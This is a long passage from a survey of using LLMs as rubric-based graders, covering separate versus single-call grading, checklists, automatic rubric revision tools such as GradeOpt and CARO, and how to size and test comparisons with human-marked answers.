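In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a cleaner test with three reasoning models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged 5,003 answer-criterion pairs twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call covering all the criteria for an answer. Both runs used the same wording for the criteria and produced a verdict on each one. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of separate calls, but it doesn't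 test a single overall grade.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using one call instead of separate calls. A positive number means one call did better. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that exactly matched the human label.

| Material | Criteria per answer | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies about health (HealthBench) | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
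| Long answers to general questions (LFQA) | 3 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 4 | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Replies in conversations about a topic (USR-TC) | 5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Replies in conversations with a persona (USR-PC) | 5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Essays by learners of English (ELLIPSE) | 6 | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| University chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 6.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
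| Single turns of a dialogue (FED-Turn) | 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 10 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |

In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points, a margin the researchers chose after seeing the data. Seven comparisons were inconclusive. In the other four, the difference was clear. A single call was better for Luna and Gemini on ELLIPSE, while separate calls were better for Luna on LFQA and for Gemini on HelpSteer2. With 27 comparisons, one or two such differences would probably arise by chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only the ELLIPSE gains stayed significant in both of their tests.

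Even if the two modes are equally accurate on average, a student's grade could depend on which one is used. Luna gave a different verdict in the two modes on 24% of the combinations. When the researchers repeated some of the one-call requests unchanged, 14% of Luna's verdicts changed. The two main runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could also account for some of the difference between modes.

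Asking for high reasoning effort didn't help either, and changed each grader's overall accuracy by no more than 0.5 points. Every run used some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning is what makes separate calls unnecessary.

Many of the remaining errors seem to have little to do with how many criteria a grader sees at once. Rao and Callison-Burch selected 84 of the most confident mistakes that the decision model Jev made on criteria with ordered levels. The LLM graders gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time with separate calls and 97% with one call, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. This is possibly because the human raters followed conventions missing from the criteria, which the graders would lack in either setup. The researchers describe this explanation as exploratory.

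### Checklists as an aid to an overall judgement

A checklist can also guide an overall judgement without replacing it. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write yes-or-no items for each task in six ways, such as with fewer items or more specific ones. The graders, GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, answered the items and then gave an overall verdict.

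The researchers suspected that a checklist would help only when the grader was unsure. Each grader therefore judged every case ten times without a checklist, and in the selective version it used one only if the ten verdicts varied enough. The results depended on the task:

- When graders chose the better of two responses, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of grader and checklist type. For six of the eight graders, having no checklist at all was the worst option.
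- When graders scored one response from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. For four graders, the basic checklist was the worst option.

Noisy labels may have hidden a benefit in the scoring task. Human annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but the correlation between their 1-to-5 scores was only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. The scoring task also had only 250 responses, compared with 885 pairs. Still, scoring one response at a time is much closer to marking students' work than comparing pairs is, so the study gives little reason to add a machine-written checklist to a grading prompt. Using checklists selectively also adds a lot of work, because it takes ten judgements to find out whether one is needed.

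Bad items don't explain most of the failures. Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had made Qwen2.5-7B's scores less accurate and removed one item at a time. For about 40% of the items, removal brought the scores closer to the human ones. Yet the researchers judged more than 85% of a sample of these seemingly harmful items usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written. They conclude that human scores are often inconsistent with people's own criteria. The grader may also have misapplied sound items. Removing an item usually changed the score only slightly, so chance probably made some items look harmful.

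### Autorubric's results

The published results for Autorubric, the grading tool by Rao and Callison-Burch, don't show whether its separate calls improve accuracy. With Gemini-3-Flash, the tool gave the right verdict on 78.0% of 819 checks of chemistry answers, and on 80.7% after the researchers added five graded examples to the prompt. GPT-4 scored 70.9% on the same task in an earlier study, but that study differed in both model and method. A small classifier trained on graded answers did better than both, at 86.8%. The later test with reasoning models also included 819 checks of chemistry answers, and separate calls made no clear difference on them for any of the three graders.

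The choice of model affected agreement much more than Autorubric's settings did. On 80 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria each, exact agreement with the reference labels was 60% for Gemini-3-Flash, 51% for GPT-5.4-nano and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose kappa was about zero. Letting a model vote several times changed its exact agreement by at most about 5 points. Asking about each criterion separately did not make Llama-3.1-8B a usable grader.

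Separate verdicts are more useful for finding out what went wrong. Gemini-3-Flash recognized 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too wordy, which one overall score would have hidden. The verdicts can also guide improvements. In another experiment, a model wrote peer reviews of scientific papers from a one-line instruction, and an LLM then rewrote the instruction using a list of the criteria the reviews had failed. The average review score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, about the same as with expert-written instructions (0.82). The same rubric supplied both the feedback and the scores, which favours the rewritten instruction. With a different grader, the score rose less, from 0.58 to 0.74.

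Two graders can still disagree often when they judge each criterion separately. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash checked reports by AI research assistants against 931 criteria, their agreement had a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of verdicts about listing things or going into depth.

### Grader strength, list length and the choice of criteria

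Weak graders don't reliably benefit from smaller questions. In the RAND study, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained the most of any model from the list of items on BioTAQ, but also lost the most from decomposition on both PERSUADE and HarmBench. It seems unusually sensitive to how the task is set out. Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists only slightly improved small models' accuracy in choosing between two responses. For the reasoning models, the number of calls rarely made a clear difference.

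There is also no good evidence that splitting helps more as the number of criteria grows. The results with reasoning models show no such trend between two and ten criteria per answer. Furuhashi and colleagues tried checklists with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual number of items, and neither length was consistently better. However, Dev and colleagues found that the error of the list-of-items method fell as lists got longer, and they suggest that it may suit long lists.

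However, some of that fall is arithmetic. Suppose a grader misjudges each item 15% of the time and is equally likely to give or withhold credit wrongly. On a one-item list, its average error is 0.15. On a ten-item list, some mistakes cancel out in the total, and the average error falls to about 0.09, even though the grader judges each item no better. A fair test would compare the list with a single rubric among questions whose lists are the same length. The BioTAQ data are too sparse for this test on the longest lists, because there is only one question for each length from 17 to 22 items.

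Whether experts or an LLM wrote the criteria doesn't explain the results by itself. Experts wrote the BioTAQ items, which helped three models, and an LLM wrote the trees that hurt grading on PERSUADE and HarmBench. But TwistDNA also had an expert rubric, and splitting it increased every model's error.

It may matter more whether the split matches how people gave the original marks. The BioTAQ rubric awards one point per item, so adding up separate verdicts follows the experts' procedure. On PERSUADE, the experts gave each essay one overall score. *Grade Like a Human* similarly found that fine-grained rubrics helped when the human markers had used the same criteria. Matching the markers' procedure doesn't guarantee better results, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still did slightly worse on BioTAQ with the list. The content of the small questions also matters, as Zhang found when comparing lists of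 the reference's points with lists of the answer's claims.

None of these studies tested the same grader on the same answers with both expert-written and machine-written criteria, which would be the simplest way to isolate the effect of who wrote the criteria.

### Average error and neighbouring categories

The RAND tables don't show whether the single rubric reduced errors between neighbouring grades. On PERSUADE's six-grade scale, a normalized error of 0.12 could mean that 60% of essays are one grade off, or that 20% are three grades off. Furuhashi and colleagues also report only overall agreement. The Autorubric paper counts near misses, but only for separate calls.

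The ELLIPSE results come closest to a comparison of neighbouring categories. Human raters scored six traits of each essay, such as vocabulary and syntax, on five levels. Rao and Callison-Burch report how often the LLM graders chose the right level and how far their scores were from the human ones on average.

| Grader | Right level, separate calls | Right level, one call | Average offset, separate calls | Average offset, one call |
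|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 14.1% | 20.0% | −1.28 levels | −1.05 levels |
| Gemini | 29.8% | 35.9% | −0.77 levels | −0.67 levels |

Both graders were too harsh, and showing them all six traits at once made them slightly less so. Even then, they chose the wrong level most of the time. Luna's accuracy rose from 12% to 26% on vocabulary but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Part of the apparent harshness comes from the labels, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

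These levels only loosely resemble the line between "partially correct" and "correct". Gurin Schleifer and colleagues studied partly correct answers and found frequent errors even with ten separate criteria, but they had no single-rubric version for comparison. A direct test would run the same grader on the same answers in both modes and produce a confusion matrix for each.

### What the extra calls cost

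The RAND study compares the cost of LLM grading with that of human grading, but doesn't compare the costs of different prompting methods. GPT-4.1 with a single rubric graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19. Each non-expert human took about five hours and cost $300, though the cost would have been about $80 at crowdworking rates. The humans' average error was also about 3 points higher than the LLM's.

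Rao and Callison-Burch do price separate calls against one call. Separate calls meant 4.9 times as many requests but increased the cost much less.

| Grader | Separate calls | One call | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.8 |
| Gemini | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.2 |

Most of the cost is for the tokens the grader writes, and it has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion whether it uses one call or separate calls. The extra spending on separate calls did not improve accuracy overall. Across all nine sets of material, Luna and Gemini were about 1.5 points more accurate with one call. Without ELLIPSE, they were slightly less accurate with one call, but the differences could be due to chance.

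The cost ratio depends heavily on the length of the answer, because separate calls send the answer again for every criterion. Suppose that there are ten criteria, that the grader writes 200 tokens about each, and that a written token costs six times as much as one it reads, roughly as with Luna. If the instructions and answer together come to $T$ tokens, the costs in units of one input token are

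$$\text{one call: } T + 12{,}000 \qquad \text{separate calls: } 10\,T + 12{,}000$$

For a short answer with $T$ = 1,500, separate calls cost twice as much. For a long report or an agent's log with $T$ = 30,000, they cost more than seven times as much.

Prompt caching can reduce the difference in cost. Providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if a recent request began with the same text. In this experiment, each request put the criterion before the student's answer, so the discount covered little more than the general instructions. Putting the answer first would extend the discount to it, but might also change some verdicts.

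Decision models are far cheaper than either mode. Jev judged all 5,003 combinations for about six cents, with all the criteria for an answer in one request. It was clearly more accurate than the one-call LLM graders in four of 27 comparisons and clearly less accurate in three. But it doesn't explain its verdicts, so a teacher could not see why a student lost a mark.

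## Revising a rubric from the grader's own confusions

A grader can apply only the rules in its prompt, whether it returns one grade or a verdict on each criterion. A teacher who already has some graded answers can run the grader on them and use its mistakes to find missing or misleading rules. Doing this by hand means reading the errors, guessing their cause, rewriting the rubric and grading everything again. LLMs now do this work in programs such as GradeOpt, from *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Shomer and colleagues, 2024), and CARO, from *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues, 2026). Both programs change only the grader's instructions, not the model.

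### Mixed errors and single confusions

GradeOpt grades 64 answers and takes eight of the mistakes at a time, whatever their kind. It prompts an LLM to explain the mistakes and suggest rules, then uses a second prompt to add the rules below the experts' rubric, which stays unchanged. GradeOpt tests the new grading prompts on validation answers, which are graded answers set aside for choosing between prompts. It keeps the best four and repeats.

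A batch of eight may include some answers that the grader marked too high and others that it marked too low. Chu and colleagues argue that an LLM that has to fix both at once writes vague rules that settle neither, a problem they call rule dilution. CARO therefore handles one confusion at a time:

1. The grader scores a batch of answers that already have human scores, and explains each score.
2. CARO builds a confusion matrix and picks the four cells with the most errors, such as the one for answers that deserved 0 but received 1.
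3. For each cell, an LLM diagnoses the confusion. It reads the misgraded answers with the grader's explanations, plus correctly graded answers from both categories that the grader was unsure about.
4. A second prompt turns the diagnosis into two or three rules.
5. Both prompts also list the other confusions, and the LLM has to avoid making those worse.
6. CARO adds each cell's rules to the current prompts separately, and also tries a version that merges all the rules in order of priority. It keeps the four best prompts, with a small bonus for covering different confusions. After up to six rounds, it chooses the prompt with the highest kappa on the validation answers.

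The check in step 5 is only the LLM's prediction. CARO does not count how many correct grades a new rule makes incorrect at each boundary, so it can reject a harmful rule only if the prompt's overall score drops.

Each new batch contains answers similar to the ones that gave the grader the most trouble in the previous round. The printed formula for trouble scores mistakes higher when they were close calls. A mistake scores nearly 1 if the grader was torn between the right and wrong labels, but only 0.05 if it gave the wrong label a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. That suits a method for sharpening the boundaries between labels, but it could neglect answers on which the grader confidently misreads the rubric.

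### Teachers' answers scored 0 or 1

In the CARO paper's main example, teachers comment on a pupil's solution to a problem about proportions. A comment scores 0 for absent or generic analysis, 1 for partial understanding and 2 for full understanding. The grader scored 42 comments incorrectly, each time too high: 25 comments that deserved 0 received 1, ten that deserved 1 received 2, and seven that deserved 0 received 2.

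One teacher wrote that the pupils "understand it partially because I understand what they are doing" and then suggested a better method. The grader gave this comment 1 instead of 0. It may have mistaken a mention of partial understanding for a demonstration of it. The LLM similarly attributed the error to phrases such as "some understanding", which sound positive but contain no analysis. It proposed scoring such comments 0 unless they give specific evidence from the pupil's work. The LLM also had examples of correctly graded comments, including a description of the pupil's procedure that had earned 1 and should still earn 1 under the new rule.

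The merged rules are less carefully written. The first-priority rules require specific calculations that show multiplicative relationships, while a second-priority rule gives a 1 for describing the procedure. If a comment fails the first-priority rules but mentions a correct calculation, a tie-breaker gives it a 0 unless it explains why the calculation shows proportional reasoning. But explicit proportional reasoning with evidence is the standard for a 2, so the prompt, read literally, leaves little room for a 1. The LLM had predicted that its fix would not increase other errors, and Chu and colleagues do not report how the 42 mistakes changed.

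### The falcon item

They do report counts for a primary-school question about how a peregrine falcon sees a pigeon. A full answer has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, the light reflects off it, the reflected light enters the falcon's eyes, and the falcon's brain processes the image. Scores run from 0 to 4. An answer with one or two of the steps gets 2, and an answer with no accurate step gets 1.

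With the original rubric, the grader gave far too many 1s and never correctly awarded a 2, 3 or 4. It gave a 1 to 24 answers that deserved a 2, which accounted for 53% of all its mistakes, and to another eight that deserved a 3. Kappa was 0.02.

CARO attributed the errors to the rubric's failure to explain how to recognise partial understanding. The new rule gave 2 to any answer with at least one correct element, unless it contained entirely irrelevant information. By the second round, the 24 errors had fallen to 4 and the grader awarded 21 correct 2s, but it now also gave 2 to nine answers that deserved 1. A further rule required an identifiable step in the light's journey for a 2 and gave 1 to vague remarks about seeing. By the fourth round, those nine errors had fallen to five, the earlier improvement had held, and kappa was 0.55.

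The first rule has no upper limit. An answer with three correct steps also has at least one, so the rule gives it 2. This may be why the grader had correctly awarded only one 3 by the fourth round. The grader improved mostly at telling 1 from 2, though Chu and colleagues describe the improvement as balanced across all the scores. Writing "one or two steps, and no more" would have kept 2 separate from 3.

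### What the revisions gained

The table gives average kappa on test answers, over three runs of each method. GPT-4o-mini did the grading and wrote the rules throughout.

| Material | Unrevised | GradeOpt | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics, 11 pass-or-fail categories | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Teachers' comments, 8 tasks | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Primary-school science, 5 questions | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
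| Average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

CARO had a higher kappa than GradeOpt on 23 of the 24 tasks, so its lead is probably not due to chance. It also cost about $2 per task, compared with $5 for GradeOpt. But GradeOpt achieved nearly three quarters of the total improvement while correcting different kinds of errors together.

The rest of the improvement may not come from separating the confusions, because CARO also gives the LLM the whole confusion matrix, includes correctly graded answers for contrast, and chooses its batches differently. Chu and colleagues did not test a version that kept those features without separating the confusions.

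Their closest evidence is that rules for a single confusion supplied the final prompt in 93% of runs, which works out to 67 of 72. Merged rules supplied the other five. However, each round offered more single-confusion rules to choose from, up to four for every merged version, or two for the pass-or-fail categories, where only two confusions are possible. Random choice would have picked a single-confusion rule about 74% of the time. The preference still looks real, but it is evidence against CARO's way of merging rules, which produced a muddle in the teachers' example, and not against GradeOpt's mixed batches.

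### What a small test set can hide

The tasks have between 199 and 434 answers each, split 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets. This leaves 20 to 43 answers per task for validation and 40 to 87 for testing. With 25 validation answers, one answer changes accuracy by 4 percentage points.

Choosing the best of many prompts on so few answers favours prompts that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks, and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh answers when rewrites were chosen using 16 answers, and 1 to 5 points higher when they were chosen using 256. CARO's published results come from separate test answers, so this does not inflate them, but CARO may often have kept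 the wrong prompt. In Hu and Tang's experiments, no more than 39% of rewrites after the first were improvements, which left many bad ones that could be chosen by luck.

Small test sets also make noise look like a pattern. Chu and colleagues say that GradeOpt's accuracy oscillates because fixing one error causes another. They cite a run that fell from 55% to 51%, but with about 50 test answers, that drop is a difference of two answers.

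Category 9 of the physics data shows how misleading accuracy can be. CARO raised accuracy from GradeOpt's 0.27 to 0.90, yet kappa fell from 0.01 to −0.02. In the GradeOpt paper, human graders gave the same students 243 fails and 9 passes. The following invented counts, for 100 answers of which four deserve a pass, give almost the same scores.

| | Correct passes (of 4) | Correct fails (of 96) | Accuracy | Kappa |
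|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 24 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| After | 0 | 90 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Before the rubric is revised, the grader passes three quarters of the answers, whether or not they should pass. After the revision, it fails nearly all of them. Accuracy rises because most answers should fail, and failing every answer would give an accuracy of 0.96. But the grader is no better at identifying the answers that should pass.

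Kappa is also unstable here, because a test set of 50 would have only about two passes. If the grader is right on 45 of the 50, kappa is −0.05 if it finds neither pass, 0.24 if it finds one, and 0.41 if it finds both.

On the physics data, CARO's average accuracy is 90%, compared with 75% for GradeOpt, and this category accounts for about 40% of the gain. Giving every answer the more common mark in each category would give an average accuracy of 83%.

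### When one rule moves several boundaries

The falcon rule caused errors in the opposite direction at the boundary it was meant to fix, and probably held answers below the next boundary too. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RubricWorld*, count such effects separately. At each boundary between two scores, $C$ is the share of wrong decisions that an edit corrects, and $D$ is the share of right decisions that it breaks. If the grader was already right on a share $a$ of the answers, the edit changes accuracy at that boundary by

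$$(1-a)\,C - a\,D$$

Suppose the grader is right 80% of the time and an edit to the rubric corrects 30% of its errors. The edit fixes 6 decisions in 100, but that gain is cancelled if it also makes 7.5% of the right decisions wrong. If the grader is right 90% of the time, making 3.3% of them wrong is enough to cancel the gain. Later rules, added when the grader is already more accurate, therefore have to be more precise than early ones. This may help explain why so many later rewrites did harm in Hu and Tang's experiments.

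The effect of a rule also depends on what else is in the rubric. In an example from Pu and colleagues, an edit to an essay rubric corrected 41 grades and made 10 correct ones wrong when it followed one earlier edit, but corrected only 7 and made 23 wrong when it followed a different one. The order of the rules can also matter. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes AI coding agents that wrote prompts for labelling educational dialogue. One revision expanded a label's rules and moved them ahead of two others, and the results got worse.

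RubricWorld predicts the correction and breakage rates for each proposed edit, tests the most promising edit and then checks it on unused answers. To pass, the data must support a correction rate of at least 80% and a breakage rate of no more than 8%. On essays graded by gpt-5-mini, this check reduced breakage to 3.2%, compared with 7.8% for a looser check, and barely lowered weighted kappa. Yet the edits that reached the check corrected only 16% of their target errors on average. Nearly all of them should have failed, and Pu and colleagues do not explain how the rubric still improved so much.

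Another way to limit side effects is to take the rules out of the prompt. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a scoring tool in which an LLM compares texts in pairs and a program then assigns scores that must obey the user's rules. On 500 essays, Attune matched 58% of human scores when its rules came from a rubric, while a prompt automatically revised from the same rubric matched 41%. The researchers had to translate the rubric into Attune's criteria by hand, so their judgement may account for some of the gain.

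### Learning the annotators' habits

These programs treat every human label as right. If an expert departs from the rubric, the program may write the departure into the rules.

One question in the GradeOpt study asks what a student understands about the lengths of shadows. A teacher replied that the proportions were equal because the time and the angle of the sun were the same. The expert gave this answer a 2, but the grader gave it a 1 for lack of evidence. GradeOpt then added a rule that such an answer earns a 2 "even if it lacks specific evidence from the student's work". However, the experts' own rubric calls for a clear and explicit analysis. The expert may have thought naming the conditions was explicit enough, or may have been generous. The new rule applies to every later answer, even though one label isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

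A revised rubric can agree well with human scores even if the original contained no scoring standard. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, started from a one-line rubric with only an instruction to give a score from 1 to 6 based on the content. Revising it raised weighted kappa on a set of school essays from 0.17 to 0.48, while revising the official rubric raised kappa from 0.26 to 0.46. The criteria added to the one-line rubric must have come from the raters' scores and the model's existing ideas about good essays. These criteria help predict the raters' scores, but the higher agreement does not show that they match what the exam board intended.

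Rules that fit one group's answers may also work less well on another's. Chu and colleagues tried GradeOpt's revised rubrics for two questions on answers from new teachers, with more than 1,200 answers per question. The table gives kappa before and after revision, with GPT-4o as the grader.

| | Original test answers | New teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.76 → 0.88 | 0.49 → 0.52 |
| Question 2 | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.70 |

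The revised rubrics were still better than the originals, but by much less. For question 1, revising again with 100 of the new teachers' answers raised kappa to 0.64.

Revised rules can even reflect how common each score was in the data used to revise them. In *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-nano scored conversations with online-shop chatbots while a program periodically revised its rubric. When low-scoring conversations came first, two versions of the program reduced the average error by 54% and 58%. Immediately after the mix of scores changed, their errors were 8% and 12% larger than with the unrevised prompt. Later revisions recovered part of the gain. With Gemma 4 as the grader, a method that only chose examples for the prompt kept its 40% improvement through the change. Kleinkop and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with overfitting but does not prove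 it.

The simplest safeguard is to show each new rule to the person who wrote the rubric and ask whether it is what they meant. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* describes an extension of GradeOpt (2025) that takes a similar approach, using questions and people's answers to revise the rubric.

### Stronger graders and rival methods

Nobody appears to have replicated CARO independently or published results for it with a stronger model. Comparing papers suggests that using a better grader could produce much of the same gain. Without any rubric revision, GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.52 on the 11 physics categories in the GradeOpt paper, close to the 0.55 that GPT-4o-mini reached with CARO. On what seem to be the same five primary-school questions, Pu and colleagues report 73% accuracy for gpt-5-mini with the original rubric, the same as GPT-4o-mini after CARO. The prompts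 and test answers may have differed, so these matches are approximate. In *HALLMARK*'s tests of citation checkers (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 with a default prompt likewise caught far more invented citations than Claude Haiku 4.5 with an optimised one, with a similar false-alarm rate.

Revision can still help stronger models. GradeOpt raised GPT-4o's average on the physics categories from 0.52 to 0.66. It also raised gpt-5-mini's accuracy on the primary-school questions from 73% to 83%, compared with 81% for RubricWorld. RubricWorld did not include CARO in the comparison, although three of its four authors had worked on CARO.

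RubricWorld's most striking result is on essays, where it raised gpt-5-mini's accuracy from 18% to 47%, while the next best method reached 24%. But giving every essay a 3 would have been right 37% of the time. On a set of short answers with four possible scores, gpt-5-mini's accuracy with the original rubric was 8%, below the 25% expected from random scoring. The starting prompts probably had some basic fault, as some of DSPy's prompts did in the RAND study, and part of the gain may come from repairing it.

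Harada and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a method that corrects mixed errors and keeps a new rubric only if it scores better on 100 validation essays. Revision helped four of the five models on the school essays but only two on essays by English learners. The learners' essays had just three score levels, and the unrevised rubrics already agreed fairly well with the human scores, so the models had fewer mistakes to learn from.

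## Testing the revised grader and referring doubtful cases to people

A revised rubric can look better than the old one because the grader happened to score a few validation answers correctly, or because it makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of another. A teacher can check whether the revision is really better by running both versions on answers that weren't used in the revision.

### A test at one boundary

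Suppose the revision aims to stop the grader from marking partially correct answers correct. The test has five steps:

1. Collect fresh answers, which nobody has used to write the rubric, choose between versions or supply examples for the prompt.
2. Run the old and new versions on all of them, with the same model and settings.
3. Choose answers for people to mark, taking a larger share of those that either version labels "correct" or "partially correct".
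4. Have two people mark each chosen answer independently, without seeing the LLM's labels. A third person settles any disagreement.
5. Count how many partially correct answers each version marks correct, and how many correct answers it marks partially correct. Compare the versions with a paired test.

The two counts need to stay separate, because a harsher rubric can reduce the first error simply by increasing the second.

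Adding extra borderline answers to the test set makes the grader's error rate look higher than it would be in class. Suppose 20% of a class's answers are borderline, and the grader gets 20% of those wrong but only 5% of the rest. Its error rate in class is 8%, but it would be 12.5% on a test set where half the answers are borderline. The teacher can correct for this by weighting each group's error rate by its share of the class's answers.

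Published results on other material are a poor substitute for this test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one and twentieth on another.

Double marking also shows how much disagreement is normal. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, two people's marks for the same computer-vision exam differed by 2.61 out of 35 on average, while the best of 171 LLM set-ups had an average error of 1.64 against the average of the two people's marks. This comparison favours the LLM because it uses the best of many set-ups and because the average of two marks is less noisy than either mark alone. A third person as good as the first two would typically be about 13% closer to that average than the first two are to each other, but that isn't enough to explain this gap.

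Even a one-sentence edit calls for a new test. In the same study, a short preamble with instructions to grade strictly raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 marks. The sentence "never give partial credit" alone made two of three models stop grading.

Another LLM can't replace the human markers, because LLMs often share mistakes. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, use agreement between LLMs only to narrow down the candidate judges. The last stage of their procedure, which they have not yet carried out, compares the remaining judges with experts who never see the LLMs' scores.

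### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the old version marks 30% of partially correct answers correct, and the teacher wants to be able to detect a fall to 20%. If each version grades a different set of answers, the size of each set comes from a standard formula, which *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses to plan comparisons of surgical treatments:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

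Here $p_1$ is 0.3, $p_2$ is 0.2 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.25. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is

$$n = \frac{(1.200 + 0.511)^2}{0.01} \approx 293$$

for each version, or 586 answers in all. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a research unit in Cambridge, gives 295 per group. Detecting a fall from 30% to only 25% would take about 1,250 per group.

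All of these must be partially correct answers. In the 2012 SciEntsBank test data, 27% of answers had that label, so people would have to mark over 1,000 randomly chosen answers to find 293. This is the main reason to oversample near the boundary. Testing for errors in the other direction requires a separate set of correct answers.

If both versions grade the same answers, the comparison depends only on answers that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $b$ be the share that the new version corrects and $c$ the share that it makes wrong. The formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, then becomes

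$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[(b+c)-(b-c)^2\right]}{(b-c)^2}$$

The table applies it to three ways in which the error rate could fall from 30% to 20%.

| Corrected by the new version | Made wrong by the new version | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 14% | 290 |
| 15% | 5% | 149 |
| 11% | 1% | 86 |

In the first row, the two versions' errors are independent. Pairing still halves the marking, because the same 290 answers are used to test both versions. When the versions share many mistakes, as two rubrics for the same LLM probably do, the test needs far fewer answers. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

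The paired test is McNemar's. It divides the squared difference between the number of corrected answers and the number made wrong by the sum of the two. If the new version corrects 22 answers and makes 8 wrong, the result is

$$\frac{(22-8)^2}{22+8} = 6.5$$

which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. If it corrects 42 and makes 28 wrong, the net gain is again 14 answers, but the result is only 2.8, so the gain could easily be luck. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions of the test. This plain one detects more real differences than the exact test or the version with a "continuity correction".

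People can save time by marking only the answers that the two versions label differently, because only these affect McNemar's test. They would still need to mark a random sample of the rest to find out how often both versions are wrong.

The formulas assume that the answers are independent, so a teacher should draw them from many students and several questions. Fifty answers from a few students who share a misconception provide less information than fifty from different students. When Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions in the same subject, six of the nine comparisons between neighbours on a leaderboard were unclear, up from four.

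A result below the threshold doesn't show that the revision failed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared prompting strategies using McNemar's test on 400 paired items, and advises reading such a result as "no evidence of effect" at that sample size. The study ran seven tests without correcting for their number. If no strategy had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 30%. A teacher should therefore choose the boundary to test before looking at the results.

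### Stable grades and correct grades

Running the grader again on the same answers needs no human marks, but it measures only how stable the grades are.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 LLM judges rate chatbot responses to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings per response. The most stable judges gave their most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least stable only 40–50%. A grader with a reference answer and less randomness may be more stable, because these judges had no reference answers and ran at a setting that makes output more random.

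A judge that gave every response the same score would be perfectly stable. The judges in this study tended toward this, with scores bunched near the top of the scale. When Llama 3 70B scored pairs of responses on a five-point scale, it scored the one GPT-4 preferred higher in only 50% of pairs and tied the two in more than 40%.

Norman and colleagues found two judges that were stable but biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had repeat-run reliabilities of at least 0.95 when they chose between two responses. But Qwen chose the response in the same position 69% of the time, even though each response appeared in both positions. A grader that scores one answer at a time can't favour a position, but it can be just as consistently lenient about missing points.

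A majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the same judge's verdict over 50 runs. But when the grader usually mislabels an answer, voting makes the error more likely. If it labels a borderline answer correctly in 30% of runs, a majority of 11 independent runs would be right only 8% of the time.

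### Damaging answers on purpose

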